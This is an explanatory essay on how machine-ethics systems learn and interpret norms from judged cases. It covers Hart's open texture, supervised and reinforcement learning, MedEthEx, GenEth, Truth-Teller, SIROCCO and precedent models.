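# How Machines Learn Norms and Their Interpretation from Permitted and Forbidden Conduct

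## What it means to learn a norm from experience

Machine ethics draws on computer science and moral philosophy to study how to build machines that behave acceptably toward people and other machines. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers 48 systems that had been built or described in enough detail to build. In some of these, a programmer wrote the rules. Others had to learn the rules from experience, such as verdicts on past cases or rewards and penalties for their own acts.

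### Norms, conditions and exceptions

A norm is a standard that makes an act obligatory, forbidden or permitted under given conditions. It may be legal, like a speed limit, or social, like queuing, or moral. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with norms, writes them with the operators O, F and P. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the usual equivalences. An act is forbidden if there is an obligation to refrain from it (Fp is the same as O¬p), and permitted if there is no such obligation (Pp is the same as ¬O¬p). A vertical bar adds a condition, so F(drive | in the park) forbids driving in the park but not elsewhere.

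Most norms also have exceptions, few of which appear in the wording. For a rule against vehicles in a public park, Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, exempt fire trucks, maintenance cars, vehicles for disabled people "and so on", but nobody can write out the whole list. Logic programs handle this with a default. The program concludes that a driver broke the rule unless it can prove the case exceptional, and it withdraws the conclusion if a new fact supplies the proof. Exceptions can also have exceptions. For example, hurting someone is wrong except in self-defence, and that exception doesn't apply if the defence was out of proportion to the attack.

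Ordinary language makes finer distinctions than the three operators do. English speakers separate what is frowned upon from what is forbidden, and *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) describes a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). Norms are also highly specific to their setting. In an early study, the same researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. A machine that has learned the norms of one scene has therefore learned little about those of another.

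Some norms tell people what to do, while others, which philosophers call constitutive, determine what an act counts as. In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager. A machine could learn the prohibition on theft correctly and still misjudge every doubtful case because it lacks the rule for what counts as stealing.

Learning a norm can therefore mean identifying it, interpreting it or revising it. A newcomer to a town may not know that its park has a rule about vehicles, and must identify the rule from what people do and what the wardens punish. A driver who has read the sign knows the rule but may still need to interpret whether it covers an electric scooter. A resident who learned both years ago may notice that the wardens have started to let scooters through, and must revise what they learned. A method that can do one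 of these tasks may not be able to do the others. Alcaraz's learning algorithm finds the exceptions to a norm, but another method must identify the norm first. In his review of the field, Alcaraz also asks whether methods can follow norm drift (change over time in a norm or in how a community applies it) without relearning everything. Several can, mostly by adjusting a running estimate as new observations come in.

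### Two fathers and a park

The classic account of why a rule's wording cannot settle every case comes from legal philosophy. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) describes two fathers taking their sons to church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat at the door and tells his son to watch, because this is how to behave.

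The second boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand, moved slowly, or put the hat under the seat, and whether the hat may go back on once they are inside. Nothing in the demonstration marks the features he should copy. He manages because he knows roughly what adults care about and what sort of occasion church is. A machine that learns from examples has the same problem, and how much of the boy's background knowledge it has varies a great deal from system to system.

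The first boy seems better off because the features have been picked out for him in words, but Hart argues that this advantage fades in borderline cases. If a rule bans vehicles from the park, a motor-car is plainly banned, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates are too. Whoever decides can only do what the second boy was doing, which is to compare the new thing with the known example and ask whether it is close enough in the respects that matter. Hart calls this property of general terms open texture, and he thought that no drafting could remove it. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aim is unsettled for cases they did not consider. If they banned cars for the sake of quiet without thinking of children's electric toy cars, they have to decide whether quiet matters more than the children's play when the first toy car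 turns up.

Hart thought that a rule's words have a core of settled meaning, which makes some cases plain, and a penumbra of doubt around it. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to an earlier version of this argument and denied that the meaning of a word could settle even the plain cases. In one of his examples, local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in a park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but Fuller argued that the word alone could not decide whether a rule against vehicles in the park excludes it. He also imagined a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a late train, has fallen asleep sitting upright and is snoring. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the second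 man and free the first without being disloyal to the law.

*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) treats the dispute between Hart and Fuller as one about whether language can fix even the core of a rule without help from the rule's purpose. The answer affects what data a learner needs. If Hart is right, a system that has the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" needs judged cases (descriptions of conduct, each with the verdict on it) only for the doubtful fringe. If Fuller is right, such a system can misjudge even an obvious truck unless its data also conveys the rule's purpose, which a bare list of verdicts may not do. The station example is more awkward for Hart because the sensible verdicts go against the ordinary meaning of "sleep" twice, letting off the man who is asleep and fining the man who is awake.

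### Five cases and a sixth

The most direct way to turn judged cases into something that a machine can apply is supervised learning. The designer supplies examples, each with a label that gives the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts a formula until its outputs match the labels. What matters in the end is generalisation, which means getting the right answer on cases outside the examples. Suppose that a learner gets these five from the park's wardens:

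| What came into the park | Motor? | Loud? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol car | yes | yes | forbidden |
| Diesel van | yes | yes | forbidden |
| Motorcycle | yes | yes | forbidden |
| Bicycle | no | no | permitted |
| Pram | no | no | permitted |

"Anything with a motor is forbidden" fits all five verdicts, and so does "anything loud is forbidden". The sixth arrival is Hart's electric toy car, which has a motor but makes hardly any noise. The motor rule forbids it and the noise rule permits it, and the five verdicts don't show which rule is right. Another thousand petrol cars and prams would not help, because the cars all have motors and are loud, while the prams have no motors and are quiet. For the same reason, both rules would get every case right in a test on new petrol cars and prams. The learner needs either a case that has only one of the two features or the wardens' rationale,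 meaning the reasons that make their verdicts correct.

Judges can make the same mistake. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, describes a court whose past cases all concerned things that run on land, have four wheels and can carry a person. A judge who defined "vehicle" by those features would ban wheelchairs and allow helicopters to land.

Background knowledge can narrow the choice, but someone has to provide it. Lanzarone and Gobbo describe explanation-based learning, in which a program uses general knowledge to prove that a past case falls under a vague term, then keeps only the conditions the proof relied on. How general the resulting rule is depends on what the programmer has entered. In their example, the program learns a rule about weapons from a killing with a gun. It learns a wider rule about dangerous objects, including poison, only if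 it also contains a statement that generalizing from weapons to dangerous objects is legitimate.

Reinforcement learning uses no labelled cases. The machine acts, receives a number as its reward, and over many trials estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, with later rewards counting for less. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. A designer can add norms by subtracting a penalty for every violation, but the result depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 15 for a quick but forbidden trip through the park and 8 for going round. With a penalty of 5, the park route is still worth 10, and the robot learns to take it. With a penalty of 10, the park route is worth 5, and the robot goes round. In both cases it has learned to weigh the penalty against the reward. Alcaraz objects on similar grounds to designs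 that put violations and task rewards on a single scale, because an obligation is not a preference to weigh against others. His own agent receives a violation signal separate from its reward.

### Where the evidence comes from

Experts can judge any case a designer gives them, including awkward ones, but their judgments may be inconsistent. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that training depends on consistent labels, and that a machine may learn the wrong rules if the labels are inconsistent or the data lacks the right features. They also observe that ethics, unlike sorting animal pictures, has no agreed standard for checking labels.

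Court decisions carry official authority, often come with reasons, and may guide later courts as precedents. But few people go to court over a clear case. Schauer recalls the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's remark that litigated cases are to disputes in general what "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is to normal life. A system trained only on court records about the park's vehicle ban would therefore get many examples of unusual devices and very few of cars.

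Unlabelled conduct, meaning records of what people do with no verdict attached, contains many ordinary cases, but nearly all of them show compliance. As Malle and colleagues point out, people who comply with a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe. If nobody drives through a park, an observer cannot tell whether a rule keeps cars out or drivers have no reason to go there. An observer can also mistake a habit for a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm.

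The outcomes of an action help to show whether a person is following a norm or a desire. People wait in line even though everyone would rather go first, which suggests that something other than desire keeps the line in order. Benefit to others also suggests a norm, and a rare act that visibly harms someone suggests a broken prohibition. To use such clues, a machine has to compare what a person did with what that person would have preferred to do. In 2019, Malle and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could make this comparison.

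Sanctions are better evidence of a prohibition than conduct that draws no reaction, and their intensity gives some idea of how much people care. A warden who shouts at a motorcyclist, for example, makes it clear to everyone in earshot that the motorcyclist broke a rule. Obligations are harder to learn this way, because people are rarely praised for meeting them, as when they stand in line. Punishment also provides less evidence in well-behaved communities, where one would want to train a machine, because a newcomer sees fewer violations there.

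A system can also learn norms by being punished for its own mistakes. Alcaraz's review finds this trial and error efficient and fairly simple to build, but the system commits several violations before it identifies the norm. Other people bear the consequences of those violations. Malle and colleagues would confine such experiments to virtual worlds, but concede that building a realistic one may be as hard as programming the norms in from the start.

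### Common, approved, legal

Half a town may cycle across the park's lawn without anyone minding, even though a by-law forbids it. If a data set labels the cycling "acceptable", the label might record that it is common or that people approve of it, and a machine trained on the data will reproduce whichever the label recorded.

Social scientists call a regularity in what people do a descriptive norm, and a standard that people demand of one another an injunctive norm. Malle and colleagues count an instruction as a norm only if enough people follow it and enough expect one another to follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they do not demand it of anyone, so it is only a widespread preference. Practice and expectation can change at different speeds, and a community sometimes keeps demanding what fewer and fewer of its members do. Legality is a separate matter that depends on what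 rules the authorities have set and how they interpret them.

Even when a label concerns a known rule, it can record the wrong thing. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes, among them a dress code and a code for dogs in apartment buildings, each with three forbidden features. They used 2,000 images or short texts for each code. Twenty people per item saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Another twenty never saw the rule and said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments and 15 to 20 for school meals and dogs. Telling people about the setting did not eliminate it.

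Models trained on the factual answers were harsher than the people who had judged violations directly. They lost as much accuracy as if 20 to 40% of their training labels had been corrupted. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict might hurt someone. The rules were invented and the participants were online workers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real boards or courts. The result is still evidence against collecting factual answers and using an if-then rule to reach the verdict.

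### Programmed, learned and hybrid systems

A programmed system, called "top-down" in the literature, applies rules that people have written. Its behaviour is predictable and people can inspect its reasons, but the programmer may lose or distort some human knowledge when translating it into code. Alcaraz adds that such systems work poorly when the results of an action are uncertain. A learned or "bottom-up" system handles variety better but is much harder to check, because its builders may not know whether it has learned the noise rule or the motor rule.

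Hybrid systems combine written norms with learning. Malle and colleagues thought the safest course was to begin with a stock of legal, moral and social norms, then update it from instruction, observation and disapproval. One of their reasons was that a machine that has learned only how to behave cannot state the norm it follows or detect a conflict between two norms. Language models have since weakened the first part of that argument because they can state norms fluently, though the norms they state may not be the ones that govern their conduct.

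A system's success on its own examples doesn't show what the data were, which kinds of conduct they left out, who labelled them, or whether the labels meant that the conduct was common, approved or legal. It also doesn't show whether the system learned the norm, an interpretation of it, or some other feature that happened to fit the same cases, or whether anything in the system changes when the community changes its mind.

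## Ethicists' verdicts turned into a principle: MedEthEx and GenEth

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have built systems that learn from ethicists' verdicts. MedEthEx advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it learned a rule from four cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a more general tool that helps an ethicist build a rule for any type of dilemma between two actions. Both systems learn only from cases on which ethicists agree.

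The Andersons started from the work of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises, returning favours and not doing harm, and that each can give way to a stronger one. The Andersons' *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes someone who has promised to clean her elderly parents' gutters today. As she leaves, a friend whose car has broken down rings for a lift and reminds her that she owes a favour. Ross left such conflicts to intuition, but intuition is no help to a machine, and it lets people favour whichever duty suits them. The Andersons wanted a rule that would settle the conflicts. They borrowed a procedure from the philosopher John Rawls, which is to generalise from judgments about particular cases, test the result on more cases, and revise it. In their systems, a learning program does the generalising.

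### Cases as numbers

One of GenEth's dilemmas is whether a car should take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The ethicist names the features that matter, such as respect for the driver's autonomy, and each feature creates a duty to maximise or minimise it. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

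Suppose the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. The ethicists prefer taking control, so GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one and stores the case as (+2, −2).

The principle it learns is a set of alternative clauses, each with a lower bound on every difference. With two duties, action *a* is preferable to action *b* if

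(Δlane ≥ v₁ and Δautonomy ≥ w₁) or (Δlane ≥ v₂ and Δautonomy ≥ w₂) or …

where Δ is the score of *a* minus the score of *b*, and the learner has to find the bounds v and w.

### How a contradicting case changes the rule

The learning method is inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. Each positive example compares two actions, with the better one first, and GenEth makes a negative example by swapping them. The negative example therefore doesn't record forbidden conduct or add evidence to the original verdict.

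GenEth begins with bounds so low that every comparison passes. It raises them until no negative example passes, and if that shuts out a positive example, it adds another clause to let that example back in. Three of the driving cases show the process. The table gives only two of the duties:

| Situation | Ethicists prefer | Δ lane | Δ autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves to a clear lane to avoid an object | leaving the driver in control | 0 | +2 |
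| Driver weaves with nothing ahead | taking control | +2 | −2 |
| Person ahead, driver has not braked | taking control | 0 | −2 |

The lane change gives the positive example (0, +2) and the negative example (0, −2). Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 is enough to separate them, so the first rule is "Δautonomy ≥ −1".

The weaving driver contradicts this rule, because the correct comparison (+2, −2) fails it and the reversed one (−2, +2) passes. GenEth narrows the old clause by also requiring Δlane ≥ −1, which excludes the reversed comparison. It then adds a clause, Δlane ≥ 1, to cover the weaving driver. The rule is now "(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1".

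The case of the person in the road is harder because its numbers, (0, −2), are already the negative example from the lane change. No choice of bounds can both accept and reject the same numbers, so if both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in some way that isn't reflected in the numbers. The ethicist can add a duty to prevent imminent harm to people. In this case, taking control scores 2 higher on that duty than not taking control, while in the lane change the two score the same. A clause requiring a difference of at least 1 on the new duty then covers this case. In the published sequence, the ethicist added this duty earlier, for the case of a driver speeding to hospital. Sometimes the duties are right but the scale is too coarse, and the ethicist widens the range of scores instead.

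The same mechanism complicates norm drift. If ethicists changed their minds about an old case, the new verdict would contradict the old one, and the contradiction would look just like one caused by a missing duty. GenEth's users can edit or delete cases and have the system relearn the rule, but somebody has to decide whether the ethicists have noticed a distinction or changed their view.

### The patient who refuses treatment

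MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* bear on the choice: non-maleficence (here, preventing harm to the patient), beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for autonomy.

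Trying again scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. To be fully autonomous, a decision must rest on a sufficient understanding of the situation and be free enough of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

Anderson and colleagues took the right answers from the published intuitions of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team. They trained the system on four cases:

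| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Δ non-maleficence | Δ beneficence | Δ autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection; long-standing religious belief | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine that would only ease a virus's symptoms; false rumours about safety | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months; convinced, against the evidence, that he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
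| Safe surgery on a large facial growth; resignation that the doctor puts down to depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

From these MedEthEx learned four clauses. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

- Δautonomy ≥ 3
- Δnon-maleficence ≥ −1, Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
- Δnon-maleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
- Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

For this dilemma, the clauses amount to the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The Andersons believe that this principle was implicit in ethicists' judgments but that nobody had stated it. They later reused it in EthEl, a system that decides when to remind an elderly patient to take medicine and when to tell a supervisor about a refusal.

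*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx as adding up weighted duties, but no set of weights fits all four training cases. Let h, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The chemotherapy verdict requires h + b > a, and the antibiotic verdict requires 3a > 4(h + b). Together they give 3a > 4a, so a must be negative, which means that respecting a patient's wishes would count against an action. But the virus verdict requires a > b and the surgery verdict requires 2b > a, and both cannot hold if a is negative. Separate clauses avoid the problem because each can set its own threshold.

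The dilemma has 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy), and the rule also gives the answers that the Andersons regard as correct for the 14 outside the training set. Twelve of those answers follow from the training verdicts. Anyone who accepts a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient should also accept one with less at stake, such as a refusal of an antibiotic that would prevent only mild complications. That reasoning settles eight cases, and similar comparisons settle another four. The rule goes beyond what the training verdicts imply only in the remaining two, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm without otherwise improving the patient's life.

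Anderson and colleagues also saw support for Ross's view that duties not to harm outweigh duties to help, since any harm justifies a second attempt, but a loss of benefit justifies one only if it is large. The evidence for this is weak because avoiding harm and providing benefit never conflict in this dilemma, and each favours trying again whenever it is at stake.

### Four domains and five ethicists

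MedEthEx's designers fixed its duties and scale in advance. With GenEth, the ethicist introduces both as the cases require. The Andersons used GenEth in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment (the dilemma MedEthEx addressed), search and rescue, and assisted driving.

The driving rule came from six cases and has five clauses. In plain terms, staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. The actual clauses are cruder. Under one, any action that is better for staying in lane is preferable, whatever else it does. Under another, any action that is better at preventing imminent harm is preferable. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a pedestrian. The lane clause makes holding the car in its lane preferable, and the harm clause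 makes letting it swerve preferable. GenEth treats a preference in both directions as a tie, so the rule ranks hitting the pedestrian equal to swerving.

None of the six cases involved a conflict between lane-keeping and somebody's safety, so nothing forced the learner to limit the lane clause. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system might do, and say that more would refine the rule. GenEth can suggest what type of case to add next. In 2006, MedEthEx's designers similarly called some of the space a clause covers "somewhat speculative" and proposed treating it as correct until a counterexample turned up. That is reasonable while ethicists are still training the tool, but for a car on the road the counterexample could be an accident.

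The Andersons devised what they call an ethical Turing test to check the four rules. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The Andersons' version tests whether a machine's choice in a dilemma matches an ethicist's. They used ethicists because they thought ordinary human conduct was too low a standard.

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions across the four domains. Their answers matched the system's 123 of 140 times (88%), and on every question a majority gave the same answer as the system. The lowest agreement for any one ethicist was 21 of the 28 questions.

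Two features of the design inflate the result. Seventeen of the questions were training cases, which the rules were built to fit, so agreement on them shows only that other ethicists shared the original verdicts. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the agreement rate is 85% (95 of 112). Only 11 questions tested the rules on new cases, and two of those concerned driving. The result is decent evidence that the training verdicts were not peculiar to one person, but much weaker evidence of how well the rules would work on unfamiliar cases.

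Most of the disagreement was about the refused treatment. The Andersons respond that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive domain. But they had originally chosen medical ethics partly because its experts agree more than experts in other fields do.

### What a code of ethics covers

A learned rule for weighing harm against autonomy can be applied only after somebody has decided what counts as harm and whether a decision is autonomous. In the surgery case, the verdict depends on the doctor's opinion that the patient's resignation comes from depression. Users of MedEthEx answer questions, and the program converts their answers into scores using a scheme that its designers drew from ethicists. Much of the interpretation therefore happens before the learned rule applies, and the people who supply the scores still have to deal with open texture.

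Dyoub and colleagues apply inductive logic programming to a case closer to that problem. Their case study is online customer service chatbots. Companies have codes of ethics for this work, but they use broad words such as honesty and confidentiality, without intermediate rules that specify what those words require in a particular exchange. Experts could hardly write out all the missing rules, so the system learns them. A trainer supplies the facts of a case and an ethical evaluation of it. The learner combines these with background knowledge to propose a rule, which then goes into the chatbot's knowledge base for use in similar cases.

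The rules are in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that handles exceptions with defaults, as in the park example. Suppose a trainer marks as dishonest a reply that praises a phone without mentioning its recall. A suitable rule might be:

dishonest(reply) ← praises(reply, product), recalled(product), not mentions_recall(reply)

The rule makes "dishonest" more concrete, which none of the Andersons' clauses does for "harm". But the learner can use only the facts it receives, so somebody still has to notice that the recall matters and include it in the description. Dyoub and colleagues explain the design but report no test of it, so it is unclear from their account how well such rules apply to new conversations.

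### Where ethicists agree

Other critics object to the choice of duties. Segerdahl, in *What is a moral machine?*, reports philosopher John-Stewart Gordon's warning that builders of moral robots may mistake a few famous principles of bioethics for the whole of ethics. Gordon had in mind programmers without training in ethics. Susan Anderson has that training, but MedEthEx did take its duties from such a list. GenEth partly answers this objection because it starts with no duties and adds them as cases require them. However, it still represents every moral consideration as a number on a scale, and it finds a missing duty only when two verdicts conflict.

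The restriction to agreed cases is more serious, because people most want guidance on the cases that experts dispute. Anderson and Anderson offer three replies. First, most ethicists reject the idea that there are no correct answers, and disputes such as the one over abortion distract from how much is settled, including the wrongness of slavery. Second, writing a dispute out in duties and degrees may resolve it, or at least show whether the two sides see different features in the case or judge their degree or weight differently. Third, machines should probably not act where ethicists disagree.

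The last reply is a sensible policy, but a learned rule cannot enforce it. MedEthEx's clauses define regions in a space of 729 possible combinations of differences, but they do not distinguish the combinations ethicists have considered from those they have not. People would have to keep the machine out of disputed cases themselves, which would require recognising those cases in advance.

In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the couple, Susan Anderson says that until recently they opposed letting machines act on their own where lives are at stake, because such decisions are controversial. She now makes an exception for driverless cars, which she expects to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. To win public acceptance, she would ask people what the cars should do when a death may be unavoidable and adopt the majority's view, probably separately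 for each society. Ethicists could challenge the resulting policies later.

In the same interview, Michael Anderson says that deep learning, which trains neural networks on large amounts of data, has little to offer machine ethics because so little ethical data exists. Developers have since trained language models on moral judgments collected from crowds, but verdicts that ethicists agree on are still scarce. Inductive logic programming can learn from a handful of them, and it produces clauses that a person can read and trace to the cases behind them. A reader can therefore find the fault in GenEth's lane clause before any car has used it.

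## Decisions of ethics boards and courts used as precedents

GenEth condenses ethicists' verdicts into one rule and applies it to new cases. Ethics boards and common-law courts keep using the old cases themselves. A board member or lawyer looks for past cases that resemble the new one, asks what the earlier decision relied on, and argues that the new case is similar or different. To use past cases as precedents, a machine must be able to compare cases and work out what a past decision commits it to.

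### Comparing two dilemmas

Truth-Teller, which Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley developed at the University of Pittsburgh, compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It makes the kind of comparison that following a precedent requires, but it cannot follow one because it stores no verdicts. In one pair from *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995), Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In the other dilemma, Terry, a Little League baseball coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit.

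The program receives each dilemma as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons for each action. It first pairs the reasons, using a hierarchy with fairness, truthfulness, benefit and avoidance of harm at the top. It pairs the right of Victor's client to know about his inexperience with the right of players on other teams to a game played by the rules, because both fall under fairness. Terry's reason to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.

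The program then adjusts the strength of the reasons. One reason is stronger than another if more is at stake. It is also stronger if it does better on at least one of trust, duty, unselfishness and support from an ethical principle, and worse on none. Fairness is stronger in Victor's case because a client trusts a lawyer more than opposing players trust a coach.

Finally, the program selects the points worth making and writes them out. For Victor and Terry, it gives an argument in each direction. Victor owes his client more, but he may hope to earn goodwill, while Terry's reasons for honesty are all principled and unselfish. The program also compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for the address of his next victim. It reports that these two dilemmas are difficult to compare because only Josh's involves a life at stake.

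Five ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The average scores out of 10 were 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. Two texts written by a law professor and a graduate student in medical ethics averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8 on the same measures. The ethicists knew that the set included texts by both people and the program, but not which were which. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures.

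Several graders complained that the program's comparisons never covered what would change if the facts were different, and they questioned some of its abstract pairings. McLaren and Ashley concede that two texts written by people are too few and that the people and the program did not compare the same pairs. One grader, Carson Strong, had proposed the method of moral reasoning that the program was a step towards. The scores suggest that the program compares cases passably, but less well than trained people do.

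### An engineering code and its cases

McLaren's next system, SIROCCO, does use cases decided by the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States. The board publishes opinions on whether engineers acted ethically. The society's code takes up two pages of NSPE's *Ethics Reference Guide*, and its provisions are very general, such as the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

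According to *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), abstract principles are hard to apply by formal deduction, so a program cannot use the logician's usual tools. Ethics boards still have to apply such principles. After studying hundreds of opinions, McLaren and Ashley (2000) proposed in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* that boards define their principles through the explanations they give in particular cases.

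Suppose an engineer inspects a block of flats for its owner, finds a dangerous crack, and keeps quiet because the owner asks him to. An opinion condemning his silence would cite the duty to hold public safety paramount, along with the crack, the owner's request and the failure to warn the tenants. A reader of many such opinions learns a good deal about what "paramount" requires from the instances alone. These instances form an extensional definition of the term, whereas an intensional definition states the conditions for applying it.

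SIROCCO stores these links between principles and facts. People first rewrite each case in a restricted language that describes its events in standard terms, using a web-based tool that helps them do so consistently. Given a new case, the program retrieves stored cases that share many types of event with it, then checks whether the events in the best candidates occur in a similar order and whether the people play corresponding parts. It follows the links in the matching cases to code provisions and past opinions that may be relevant, but it does not decide whether the conduct in the new case was ethical. For an engineer who finds a faulty lift and whose client demands secrecy, it would return the opinion about the crack and the provision on public safety.

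*Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked the links and with a program that searched the full text of the cases. The full system was better than both at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to new problems. This is good evidence that experts' explanations contain information about a principle's meaning that its wording does not. However, the test only covered relevance, and two engineers may agree that public safety is relevant but disagree about whether their colleague did enough to protect it.

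### One precedent and a proof

SIROCCO needs a large collection of opinions because each one illustrates a principle in only a few circumstances. Explanation-based learning, which Lanzarone and Gobbo apply to vague terms, can derive a general rule from a single precedent if it has enough background knowledge.

Suppose a library bans anything that endangers the books, and a librarian has turned away Ana, who was carrying an open cup of coffee into the reading room. The method needs four inputs:

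- the target concept, which is the vague term "endangers the books"
- the training example, which is the set of facts about Ana, including her red scarf
- the domain theory, which is general knowledge in the form of rules
- the operationality criterion, which lists the concrete terms that the final rule may use, here "carries", "coffee", "no lid" and "in the reading room"

The domain theory might contain these rules, where P is a person and X a thing:

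endangers_books(P) ← carries(P, X), can_spill(X), near_books(P)

can_spill(X) ← liquid(X), no_lid(X)

liquid(X) ← coffee(X)

near_books(P) ← in_reading_room(P)

The program first proves that Ana endangered the books. Coffee is a liquid, a liquid without a lid can spill, and anyone in the reading room is near books. Every branch of the proof has to end in one of the concrete terms. The program then keeps the conditions that the proof used and replaces Ana and her cup with variables:

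endangers_books(P) ← carries(P, X), coffee(X), no_lid(X), in_reading_room(P)

The new rule leaves out the scarf because the proof did not use it. Hart's second boy had to guess whether his father's use of the left hand mattered, but the program does not have to guess because it has the domain theory. The new rule also uses terms that an attendant at the door can check. A robot that cannot tell coffee from tea would need a different list of concrete terms, perhaps with "liquid" in place of "coffee", and would learn a broader rule. Lanzarone and Gobbo note that researchers disagree about how to choose this list.

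Everything in the learned rule already followed from the domain theory. The precedent only showed which of the theory's consequences was worth storing in a convenient form. The standard version of the method therefore needs a complete and correct theory. Such a theory is rarely available, and the gaps are usually in the vague terms.

Lanzarone and Gobbo fill some gaps with a hierarchy of classes, which is how their rule about weapons widened to cover dangerous objects. In the library, the designer might list coffee as a drink, and drinks and paints as liquids. If the designer lets the rule widen only as far as drinks, a visitor may carry in a pot of paint. The librarian's decision about Ana is no evidence for or against stopping at drinks, so the designer has decided this part of the interpretation.

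Lanzarone and Gobbo also sketch a method based on analogy, which applies the conclusion from one case to another case with corresponding elements. If ink plays the same role in Ben's case as coffee did in Ana's, the program concludes that Ben endangered the books too. Somebody may also have to enter the correspondence between ink and coffee. They demonstrate both methods on toy programs, and neither demonstration involves a precedent with strong reasons on both sides.

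### Precedents as a ranking of reasons

The philosopher John Horty's model of precedent starts with such conflicts. It describes cases by their factors, which are fact patterns that count for or against a verdict. Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, calls this the principal way of representing cases in research on AI and law. A precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason, meaning the factors on the winning side that the court relied on. The court's decision ranks this reason above the factors on the losing side. Later courts may add to this ranking but may not contradict it.

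*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) applies the model to Hart's example of a park where vehicles are banned. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because its motor makes it fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and that this reason outweighs its recreational use. A motorised scooter raises the same two reasons, so the next court must also call it a vehicle. A child's tricycle is recreational and slow, so the court has no reason to ban it and must let it in. No earlier court has weighed an ambulance's emergency function, so the court may decide either way, and its decision will extend the ranking of reasons.

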